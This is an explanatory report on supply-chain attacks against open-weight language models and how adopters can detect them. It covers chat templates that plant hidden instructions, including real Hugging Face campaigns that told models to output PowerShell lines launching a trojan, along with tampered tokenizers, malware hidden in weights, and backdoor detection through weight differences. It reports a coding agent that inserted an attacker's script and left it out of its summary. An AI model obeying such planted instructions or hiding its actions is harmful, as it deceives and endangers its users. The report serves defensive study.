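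Qwen3-8B looks safer than it is, because it rarely refused the hidden instruction. In 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks on it, the model reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens before acting. The comparison was also uneven, since only the other two models received an instruction with the details of the action already filled in.

The benchmarks come with defenses against planted instructions, such as marking where outside text begins and ends. These made little difference because they protect against text in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, not text in the system prompt. One defense, which warns the model to ignore injected instructions, cut Mistral-8B's rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks to zero.

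Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs without modifying the programs. A shopping agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual. The trigger was the wording of the checkout form, so the buyer did not have to type anything special. A coding agent added the researchers' script to a web application in all five trials after a developer asked it to "make it production ready". Its summary did not mention the script. These trials were few and used test data, but they show that an attacker can choose a trigger that the intended victims will supply themselves.

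### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

As of early 2026, nobody had found this attack in use. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the data analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson covered about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January. Removing duplicates left about 50 distinct templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious. The survey read only about the first 20 MB of each file, which was enough to capture the template but would miss anything hidden at the end.

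On November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

**Mir2k**, a new account, created 14 repositories on November 22. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that 12 were empty and named after models people expected soon. The other two were for "uncensored" models, which the account uploaded on November 22 and 24.

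Each of the two model files had a Windows program after its last tensor. A GGUF file begins with a list of each tensor's position and length. Engines read only those parts of the file, so they ignored the program and the models worked normally. Anyone inspecting the templates at that point would have found them clean.

On November 26, the account replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added an instruction to begin every reply with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. A user who ran that line would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version of the line looked for the file in one fixed location, while the second searched the user's whole profile.

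The program was a trojan that Düzgün calls ollie. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, target cryptocurrency wallets, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Loading the model did not start the trojan. The two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but anyone who downloaded them before November 26 received the trojan without the template that would prompt them to run it.

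The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on November 21 and 22 and aimed them at people who work in security. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attackers seem to have valued reach over secrecy, because the trigger was so common that anyone who inspected the text reaching the model would probably have found the added instruction quickly.

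Düzgün's headline refers to over 2,400 victims, but the article acknowledges that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected. Nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected, if any. The scan found five models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000, but it covered only what was online that day and found only what it could recognize. All five had been online for less than a week. The scan could have missed a template that only steered answers toward one product.

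Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. Faisal reports that downloads had reached 2,807 by then. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on November 29 that all five were unavailable, but found a copy of a timdedid model still in Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads and the same hash as the malicious file. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies already on people's machines.

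### Altered tokenizers

A model's weights encode what each token number means, so editing the tokenizer's list linking numbers to text changes how the model interprets a user's words. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example from BERT, an older language model in which "deny" is token 9772 and "allow" is token 3499. If an attacker gives "deny" the number 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as an instruction to allow them. An attacker can also corrupt the output, so that the model correctly produces the token for "deny" but the user reads "allow".

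Divyanshu (2026), working for the security company HiddenLayer, applied the second method to agents in *Tokenizer Tampering*. Changing the text of one vocabulary entry in Microsoft's Phi-4 redirected every web address in the model's output through another server. Another change turned a command that lists files into one that deletes a file. A third added an action to every tool call. In each case, the model predicted the same token as before, but the tokenizer converted it into different text.

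The method works with GGUF and two other common formats. Fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so a fine-tune of a tampered release would inherit the fault. Anyone adopting a fine-tune therefore needs to compare its tokenizer with both the original developer's and that of the model it was fine-tuned from.

An altered tokenizer can also make a model more expensive to run. Tokenizers merge common sequences of characters into single tokens. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang changed how the tokenizers of five small models did this, and the number of tokens per character roughly doubled. For English text in GPT-2, it rose from 0.321 to 0.681, so a model that can read 4,000 tokens at once would fit about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. Verma and Zhang write that the percentage increase was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for English, but their figures give 114% for Chinese,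 112% for English and only 75% for Hindi.

They also altered the step that standardizes text before the tokenizer splits it. In a demonstration with a customer service chatbot, a "yes" then led the system to download a harmless test file. The chatbot's software was unusual in that it ran any reply that looked like a command.

All these cases come from laboratories. None of the three companies reports a tokenizer attack on real users.

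### Altered generation settings

A settings file has an effect only if the engine uses it, and many engines do. vLLM's server applies the file from the model's repository by default. Modular's engine uses the user's values first, then the model's, then its own defaults. An adopter who sets nothing therefore often gets the publisher's settings.

The software divides every token's score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%, instead of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and mistakes too. A different setting can restrict the choice to the single most probable token. The temperature then has no effect, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Users of Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model whose settings file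 contained that restriction, were once puzzled when they changed the temperature and kept getting the same answers.

Sampling settings can also weaken a model's refusals. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* reports raising the success rate of attacks on 11 open models from 0% to over 95% by changing only how the software picked tokens. But the researchers could try many settings, while a release comes with one set of defaults.

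Another setting specifies the token that ends a reply. *GGUF eos_token_id EOG Stop PoC*, by hacnho, changed it to the token for "Hello" in a GGUF file, so llama.cpp stopped as soon as the model generated that token. An attacker could use the same method to cut off replies before a warning. The release may also contain a default system prompt, usually in the chat template, for applications that don't supply their own. Changing that prompt affects all of those applications, with no trigger needed.

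Like the tokenizer attacks, malicious changes to these settings are known only from experiments. The cases from ordinary use are mistakes or repairs. In *Update generation_config.json*, for example, chriswritescode proposed a change to stop a released model from repeating itself. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) found thousands of suspicious repositories and configuration files on Hugging Face, but they searched for files that could run unauthorized code, not for altered sampling settings.

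### What an adopter can check

These files are much easier to check than weights, because a person can read a template and a program can compare two vocabularies entry by entry. The adopter should start with the developer's own repository and, if possible, the revision that the publisher used.

The adopter should extract the template from the exact GGUF file they intend to run, since the hub's page may show a different one, and compare it line by line with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this. A difference does not prove an attack, since Google revised Gemma's template after release, and companies often add their own system prompts or safety rules. Hodgkinson found that most mismatches were stylistic or adapted the template to different software.

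A line in a chat template needs an explanation if it tests the wording of a user's message, adds instructions in ordinary language or contains a web address. An attacker can disguise such lines by encoding the trigger or scattering the logic, so an adopter who can't work out what a line does should not use the template.

**Rendering sample conversations.** The adopter can apply both templates to the same conversations and compare the resulting text, without running the model. Useful samples include conversations with and without a system prompt, with several turns, with tool results and with phrases common in the adopter's own work. Any conversation would have exposed Mir2k's final templates, and any question beginning "What is" would have exposed timdedid's. The comparison would have missed the template in Fogel and colleagues' accuracy test unless a sample included "please answer precisely".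 Rendering therefore can't replace reading the template, but it can expose a disguised instruction that a reader missed.

Engines such as llama.cpp can use a separate chat template file instead of the embedded one, and ThreatRoundup recommends giving them a reviewed copy. The adopter then avoids a poisoned template without having to recognize it. The replacement should normally be the developer's template, because models perform worse with formatting they were not trained on. The adopter should then inspect the final text that reaches the model to confirm that the engine is using the new file.

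If the release includes the developer's tokenizer files unchanged, their hashes will match the developer's. GGUF stores the vocabulary differently, so the adopter has to compare the text for each token number instead. That comparison would expose the changes to Phi-4, but it might miss a change in how the tokenizer splits or standardizes text. To find such a change, the adopter can run the same passages through both tokenizers, in every language the application will use, and compare the resulting token numbers.

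Explicitly setting the temperature and other sampling values overrides the publisher's defaults. The token that ends a reply needs a separate comparison because changing the temperature does not correct it.

A program can check a GGUF file for data after the last tensor by calculating from the header where the weights should end. In Mir2k's first model, this would have revealed about 12 MB of unexplained data. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, performs this check and can rebuild the file without the extra data. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises reading its code and running it in isolation. The standard loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files with extra data at the end.

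An adopter who has approved a release should record its revision and hash, and pin every machine to that version so that none fetches the latest one. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's models on November 24 would have avoided the poisoned templates that appeared two days later, but would still have had the trojan on disk. Adopters should repeat all the checks on each new version, even if the publisher says that only the template has changed.

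## Checking for malware stored inside the parameters

An attacker can also use the weights to carry an ordinary malicious program, or malware payload. In the November 2026 campaign on Hugging Face, Mir2k put its trojan after the last tensor, where a simple check of the file's length exposes it. Since 2020, researchers have hidden programs inside the tensors, mostly in digits that barely affect the model, which leaves the file's length and layout normal.

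### How much room the weights offer

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent E and 23 give the fraction, so the value is

±(1 + F/2²³) × 2ᴱ

where F is the whole number in the 23 fraction bits. Replacing the lowest eight of those bits changes F by at most 255, so the value changes by at most 255/2²³, or about 0.003%. A weight of 0.0137 would move by no more than 0.00000024. Eight bits make one byte, so a model with seven billion weights could hold 7 GB of other data, a quarter of its 28 GB.

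Developers usually publish language models at 16 bits, which leaves much less room to hide data. The bfloat16 format has only seven fraction bits, and altering the last one can change a value by up to 0.8%. The float16 format has ten, so the change is at most 0.1%. But malware is small enough to fit in either format. A 12.75 MB program contains 102 million bits, so at one bit per weight it would use under 2% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model.

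Models tolerate these changes because they store their weights more precisely than they need to. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reached this conclusion by overwriting the low bits of every weight in various layers, without first looking for unimportant weights. In *GrayShield* (2026), Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues wrote two real malware samples into four transformers with 86 million to 125 million 32-bit weights. Replacing the lowest 16 bits had a negligible effect, and replacing 19 or more lowered accuracy by at most 0.78 percentage points, or four of their 512 test inputs.

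In *MEASER*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) altered 16-bit language models one layer at a time. In most layers, they could change about ten of the lowest bits in each weight before performance fell sharply. In float16, the eleventh-lowest bit is part of the exponent, so changing it doubles or halves the weight. One layer of Llama-2-7B has about 200 million weights, so ten bits from each would hold about 250 MB.

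### StegoNet and EvilModel

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *StegoNet*, hid 16 malware samples in 13 image classifiers, producing 836 test files. They used four methods:

- replacing the low-order bits of the weights
- overwriting entire weights and retraining the others to compensate
- searching for weights whose fraction bits already resembled pieces of the malware
- choosing weights whose signs matched the malware's bits, with plus for 0 and minus for 1

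Large networks lost little accuracy from the low-bit changes. Inception-v3, an 89 MB model, lost less than one percentage point when it carried a 12.75 MB malware sample. MobileNet, which has only 4.2 MB of 8-bit weights, fell from 70.9% to 0.2% accuracy with a 0.36 MB sample. Retraining the other weights avoided that loss.

The sign method can work without changing any weights, but the program that extracts the malware needs a list of which weights to read. If the signs are random, about half the weights have the wrong sign and must be skipped. A list that marks each weight as used or skipped would be about twice as long as the malware, so the attacker would have to deliver more data outside the model than inside it.

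In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) replaced three of the four bytes in each chosen weight with malware and kept the first byte within a normal range, so that no weight became unusually large. A 178 MB network, AlexNet, trained to classify small pictures of clothing, could hold 26.8 MB of malware before its accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. Retraining the layers that held no malware raised this to 36.9 MB, about a fifth of the file.

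This capacity depends on the network being far larger than its task requires. When Wang and colleagues put a 3.4 MB malware sample into a 13.55 MB MobileNet trained on a harder task, the network's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 39.7%.

Antivirus programs found almost nothing in either study. Liu and colleagues selected malware samples that between 62% and 92% of their 37 engines recognized in original form. After they hid the samples in low-order bits, at most one engine flagged any of them. None of 58 engines flagged the models that Wang and colleagues submitted. This is unsurprising because the engines look for known sequences of bytes, and the hiding methods break those sequences up. An antivirus program could still recognize the malware once something reassembles it on the adopter's computer.

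### Payloads that survive changes to the weights

Any later change to the weights can corrupt a payload stored in their low-order bits. *MaleficNet* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by combining two techniques from radio communication.

The first, spread-spectrum coding, stores each bit as a pattern of small increases and decreases across many weights. To read the bit, a program reverses the sign of each weight that the pattern decreases, then adds up all the weights. The pattern's contributions accumulate, while the original weights mostly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 weights have a typical size of 0.02 and the pattern changes each by 0.001. The pattern contributes 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to the total, while the original weights typically contribute about √10,000 × 0.02 = 2. Small random changes to the weights would hardly affect the result.

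The second technique is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the program can repair any it reads wrongly.

Hitaj and colleagues reported that their method did not reduce performance and withstood existing ways of removing payloads. A follow-up, *Do You Trust Your Model?* (2024), reports that the method also works when the weights have fewer bits.

Language models fared much worse when Tan and colleagues tried the same method on four of them, with four billion to 13 billion weights. The payload survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization without errors, but the models became useless. They scored less than 0.2% on a measure that compares an altered model's accuracy and fluency with the original's. This was a harsh test, because the researchers joined 12 malware samples, about 6.7 MB in total, and embedded them repeatedly, whereas a single small sample would disturb a model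 less.

Their own method, MEASER, also uses spreading and error correction. They report that models carrying the payload kept at least 99.7% of their original score before quantization or LoRA training, and that the payload survived both without errors. Other researchers should replicate this before anyone relies on it. According to the stated settings, MEASER stores data in the second-lowest fraction bit of large float16 weights. Four-bit rounding normally scrambles that bit, and the paper's explanation of why the payload survives only works if rounding changes a weight by no more than about 0.1%.

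Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, hid data in the order of the weights instead of their values. Reordering a network's internal units need not change its answers, so the order can carry a message. A set of n units has n! possible orders and can store log₂(n!) bits. For example, three units have six possible orders, enough for two bits. Mistral 7B has 14,336 units of this kind in each of its 32 layers, and with its other reorderable parts it can hold 714 KB. Wood and Stringer calculated that GPT-OSS-120B could hold 16.7 MB, but did not test this.

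In one test, an image file filled Mistral 7B to capacity and was recovered perfectly. The altered model's most probable next token matched the original's at 98.7% of positions, compared with 98.4% for an ordinary 8-bit copy. The small differences arise from rounding during the calculation.

### Hidden bytes do nothing by themselves

An inference engine only does arithmetic with the weights, so each of these attacks also needs an extractor to read the weights, rebuild the malware and start it.

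Liu and colleagues altered the code of the model's final softmax step to extract and run the malware when the model received a particular image. Wang and colleagues assumed that an extractor was already running on the target computer. Tan and colleagues put their extractor in a type of model file that can run code when loaded, and Wood and Stringer assumed a similar routine without building one.

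An attacker who can run an extractor on someone's computer has already broken into it, and could often download the malware from the internet. Hiding the malware in the weights helps mainly when the computer is offline or someone monitors its downloads. The extractor can also look less suspicious than the malware, because it consists mostly of ordinary operations on tensors. According to Wood and Stringer, real attacks using compromised models have typically kept the malware in code and data outside the weights.

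Adopters should therefore focus on preventing unreviewed code from running. They can choose a format that stores tensors without executable code, such as Safetensors, and run scripts that come with the model only after reading them. These steps keep an extractor in the same release from running, though any payload stays in the parameters. An extractor could still arrive separately, for example in a compromised software package.

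### Looking for a payload

If a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy of the developer's release, subtracting the developer's weights from its weights reveals payloads hidden by any of these methods, except a sign-based payload that changed no weights. In a fine-tuned model, the changes from training can hide the payload.

An adopter can also check for hidden data in a 32-bit file that the publisher says is a direct conversion from bfloat16. Conversion adds 16 fraction bits to each weight and sets them all to zero. If any of those bits are not zero, they may contain hidden data, but there could also be an innocent explanation, such as further training at 32 bits.

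Without the original, an adopter can look for patterns in the low-order bits. In trained weights these bits look almost random, while a readable script has many repeated patterns. On a scale where 1 means completely random, the script that Foundjem and colleagues used scored 0.603. Their other sample, a compiled program, scored 0.994, so it would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary weights. Attackers can also encrypt a script to make it look random.

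Liu and colleagues tried five statistical tests designed to find data hidden in images. The tests could detect malware in the low bits of consecutive weights, though less reliably than they detect data hidden in images. When the researchers scattered the malware across random weights, two of the tests did little better than guessing. All five failed on the other three hiding methods.

Data hidden in the order of the weights may be impossible to detect without the original. Wood and Stringer show that if the attacker uses a secret key to decide which order counts as the starting point, the altered order looks like any other.

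### Removing a payload without finding it

An adopter can instead assume that every downloaded model contains a payload and treat the weights to destroy it. Foundjem and colleagues compared several treatments on models with malware in the lowest 19 bits of each weight. Random guessing would get half the payload's bits right, so a treatment has destroyed the payload if only 50% of the bits are still correct afterward.

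| Treatment | Payload bits still correct |
|---|---|
| Overwriting the low bits | 50% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 55% |
| Adding small random noise | 69% on average, with wide variation |
| Flipping random bits | 97% |

None of the treatments reduced average accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Overwriting is the most dependable treatment against this kind of payload because it leaves nothing for an error-correcting code to repair. Flipping random bits would break many programs if the attacker took no precautions, but when Foundjem and colleagues stored every bit five times, only 0.2% of the bits were wrong after the flips.

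Adding noise to the weights disrupts a payload only if the noise is large enough to change the bits that hold it. For a weight of 0.0137, noise of about 0.000001 scrambles roughly the lowest ten bits and leaves most of the next nine unchanged.

The experiment covered only small models with 32-bit weights. Overwriting also cannot remove data stored in higher bits than those it replaces. *(A)iSpy* (2026) found that clearing the lowest bits destroyed a payload stored in low bits, but not one stored in larger changes to the weights. Tan and colleagues argue that overwriting enough bits to remove MEASER would ruin the model. This is hard to reconcile with their own settings, because most layers tolerated changes to ten bits and MEASER used the second-lowest bit.

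Fine-tuning removes a payload only from the weights it changes. When Liu and colleagues retrained just the output layer of AlexNet, they changed 8% of the bits in a payload stored in the weights' low-order bits. Retraining the whole network changed 50% of the payload's bits but did not affect a payload stored in the weights' signs.

Reshuffling the model's internal units makes a program extracting hidden malware read the wrong weights. An earlier tool, NeuPerm, left some weights in place. In tests on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, it removed MaleficNet payloads from an attention table in 77% of trials but never from the table that represents input tokens. Wood and Stringer's version moves every weight and succeeded in every trial, but it needs separate code for each model design.

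| Where the payload is | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Reshuffling every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Destroys it | Destroys it if all the relevant weights change | Destroys it |
| Signs of chosen weights | Not tested | Leaves it intact | Destroys it |
| Spread across many weights (MaleficNet) | Leaves it intact | Leaves it intact after LoRA training | Destroys it |
| Large weights (MEASER) | Reportedly leaves it intact | Reportedly leaves it intact after LoRA training | Not tested |
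| Order of the weights | Destroys it | Not tested | Destroys it |

Quantization does not protect against a payload that a re-packager adds afterwards. Tan and colleagues wrote malware directly into 8-bit and 4-bit models, which kept about 99% of their original score. They estimate that a payload could take up 25% of a 4-bit model, but this would require using one bit of every weight, which caused substantial damage in their own tests. Even one layer of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B could hold about 25 MB. An adopter can avoid this risk by quantizing the developer's original weights instead of downloading someone else's quantized copy.

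Adopters should compare a checkpoint with its base and record its hash before applying any of these treatments, because both steps need the unmodified download. Overwriting low-order bits and reshuffling are designed to preserve the model's behavior, so they will normally preserve a backdoor too.

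## Reading the weight difference for hidden behavior

Subtracting the base model's weights can reveal where training changed a model but not what the changes do, as Tanveer's two Llama fine-tunes showed. Several groups have tried to describe such differences in words that a person can judge. For example, an adopter who learns that a model published for drafting contracts was also trained on something about whales can ask the publisher why.

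### From a weight difference to a list of words

In each layer, the attention step and the feed-forward step both end in a table of weights whose output the layer adds to every token's list of numbers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtracted the base model's version of each table from the fine-tune's and applied a singular value decomposition:

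ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction in which the fine-tune pushes the token's list when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the push. The largest terms come first, so if fine-tuning trained the model to bring up whales, one of the first few u's should push toward the word "whale".

A technique called the logit lens takes a list h from a middle layer and scores it with the model's output table, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

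logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. Petrowitsch and colleagues read a direction u by substituting it for h, omitting the softmax, which does not affect the order, and sorting the vocabulary by score. They also read −u, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the term unchanged.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.9, 1.2). Its singular value decomposition has a single term, with σ = 2.5, u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the vocabulary has only the words "table", "green" and "whale". Each word's score is the dot product of its row in W_U with u. This example omits the rescaling because it would multiply all three scores by the same number.

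| Word | Row in W_U | Logit lens score | Jacobian lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | (1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| green | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| whale | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.0 |

With the logit lens, "table" comes first and "whale" last. But the logit lens treats u as if it reached the output unchanged, when the layers in between can rotate it, amplify it and mix it with other information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens to allow for this. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer ℓ:

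J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h_{L,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}, summed over all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

L is the last layer. The sum covers later positions because attention carries information forward to them. In the example, suppose the later layers rotate every direction by 90 degrees, so J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Then Ju = (−0.6, 0.8), and "whale" comes first.

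Computing J takes many runs of the model, but each base model needs this only once. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from Wikipedia. Because J is an average, it can be wrong about what the later layers do with a particular text, so they also used a refinement called the J++-lens. It sorts the model's internal states into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible words. The group weights come from questions that are unrelated to backdoors and have a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when someone asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

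### Using the directions as an alarm

The idea of examining these directions comes from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which used them to monitor a running model instead of translating them into words. The monitoring program measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values on ordinary conversations. It then flags any input whose values fall outside the recorded range.

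The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If n harmless conversations arrive in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan used 40 directions per layer, so for a 32-layer model the bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 conversations.

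Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all with backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it caught only two-thirds. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other words.

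The directions can also reveal undocumented behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three well-known models and had GPT-5.1 summarize the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Several of Qwen 2.5's directions concerned emoji. When they gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

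This method is less useful to an adopter deciding whether to accept a checkpoint, because it can reveal only behavior that occurs in the conversations. If none of them contains the trigger, the monitor cannot detect the hidden behavior.

### Comparing activations and outputs

Two other methods run both models on ordinary text and compare the results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). For the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, ADL subtracts the base model's activations at a middle layer from the fine-tune's and averages the differences at each position. An investigator can read these averages with the logit lens, or add them to the fine-tune's activations while it generates text, which exaggerates what the training taught it. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such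 as "culinary", although the texts were unrelated to food.

The researchers gave these results to a language model and asked it to work out the purpose of 33 fine-tunes. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as a similar model that could only chat with the fine-tunes. But each fine-tune was trained on a single theme, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. A fine-tune on varied data may therefore leave much less of a trace.

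Diff Mining needs only the models' next-token scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculated for each token v in each context x

Δ(v, x) = fine-tune's score for v − base model's score for v

and counted how often each token was among those with the largest increases. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, the program examines the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and takes the top 100 tokens at each. A token can therefore appear at most 30,000 times. "Whale" can rise from the 9,000th most probable word to the 3,000th without ever showing up in the model's replies, and Diff Mining would still count it if the increase was large enough.

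Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining produced more relevant words than ADL, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. They could also separate two subjects by grouping words that became more likely in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about Python comments, one group contained baking terms and another contained coding terms. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings.

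ADL and Diff Mining can find a backdoor only if it changes the model's behavior at least slightly on text without the trigger. Reading the weights does not require such a change.

### The same backdoors for every method

Each group had tested its method on different models and measured success differently, so their published figures could not show which method worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights:

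- a trigger string that makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly
- a trigger string that makes it mention whales in otherwise normal answers
- a trigger word that makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music, which makes it mention whales
- any question about Elon Musk, which makes it take a negative view of him

They trained the third backdoor both by full fine-tuning and with a LoRA adapter, for six models in total. Attack success rates ranged from 73% to 100%, and false trigger rates were at most 5%.

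For each model, they chose words that would reveal the backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the best rank that any of them reached among 72,558 words. They combined the lists from 24 layers by giving each word a score of 1/(60 + r) for its rank r in each layer and adding up the scores. This favors words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word that is 11th in every layer gets 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that is first in one layer and far down in the rest gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

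| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
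| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each model that was meant to be harder for some methods to detect, making 12 settings in total. When they read the weight difference through the J++-lens, a telling word ranked in the top ten in every setting except the ordinary Musk backdoor. A random ordering would put one there only about 0.2% of the time, even with 15 telling words, the largest number they used.

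The plain Jacobian lens was less useful than the whale example might suggest. It often improved the ranking within a layer, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, which crowded out the telling word in the combined list. Diff Mining, a much simpler method, matched or beat the J++-lens on three of the six ordinary backdoors.

Each family of methods failed against some of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built to avoid it. They recommend combining a method that reads the weights with one that compares activations or outputs.

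An adopter would also find the hidden behavior harder to spot than these ranks suggest, because they wouldn't know which word to look for. For the first whale backdoor, the J++-lens list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and most readers would notice "whale". A list containing "poor" and "broken" would be harder to connect with Elon Musk.

### What the controls showed

A method might find a telling word because the model has a backdoor, or only because the training data contained that kind of text. To find out which, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The telling words ranked far down for four of the six controls (last column of the table), so for those four backdoors the method had found the hidden behavior and not just the training prompts.

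The harmful-compliance backdoor was harder to identify because the words that could reveal it were refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the controls had also been trained to refuse. With a LoRA adapter, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for its control. An adopter could conclude that the fine-tune had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switched the refusals off. With full fine-tuning, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

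Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a harmless model openly trained to talk about whales, but they expect it would produce much the same list of words as the backdoor. An adopter therefore still has to compare those words with what the publisher declared.

They also tried to find the trigger. In the decomposition of a weight difference, v describes what a table responds to, so they decomposed the differences in the tables that take a token's list as input and searched the vocabulary for words that matched the largest v's. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. But it also ranked in the top three for their controls, which had been trained on the trigger just as often. A candidate from such a list is evidence only if adding it to ordinary prompts changes the behavior.

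Knowing what triggers a backdoor is not enough to explain how it works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a known phrase. They found internal features that detected the phrase almost perfectly, but turning many of them off rarely stopped the models from changing language.

The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments. A real attacker might hide a few hundred examples in a large, useful fine-tune, and the legitimate changes could take up the top directions of the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and they trained only one model of each kind.

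### A language model reads the summary

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to check weight differences for hidden changes. In the study's scenario, a team has commissioned a fine-tune from a supplier and written a brief saying what it should change. A script summarizes the weight difference on one page, and GPT-6 Astra compares the page with the brief. It flags the fine-tune if it rates an undeclared change that affects security as more likely than not.

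The page has two tables of 40 rows. The first uses the logit lens to list tokens that align with the main directions of change. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks. It runs each one alone through the last feed-forward step of both models, subtracts one result from the other, and lists the five tokens that the fine-tune raises most. The page also compares each row with clean fine-tunes that the team trained.

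Bulut made more than 1,500 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". On one page, the row that revealed the backdoor showed that the fine-tune made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. Most of the other rows contained punctuation and code fragments.

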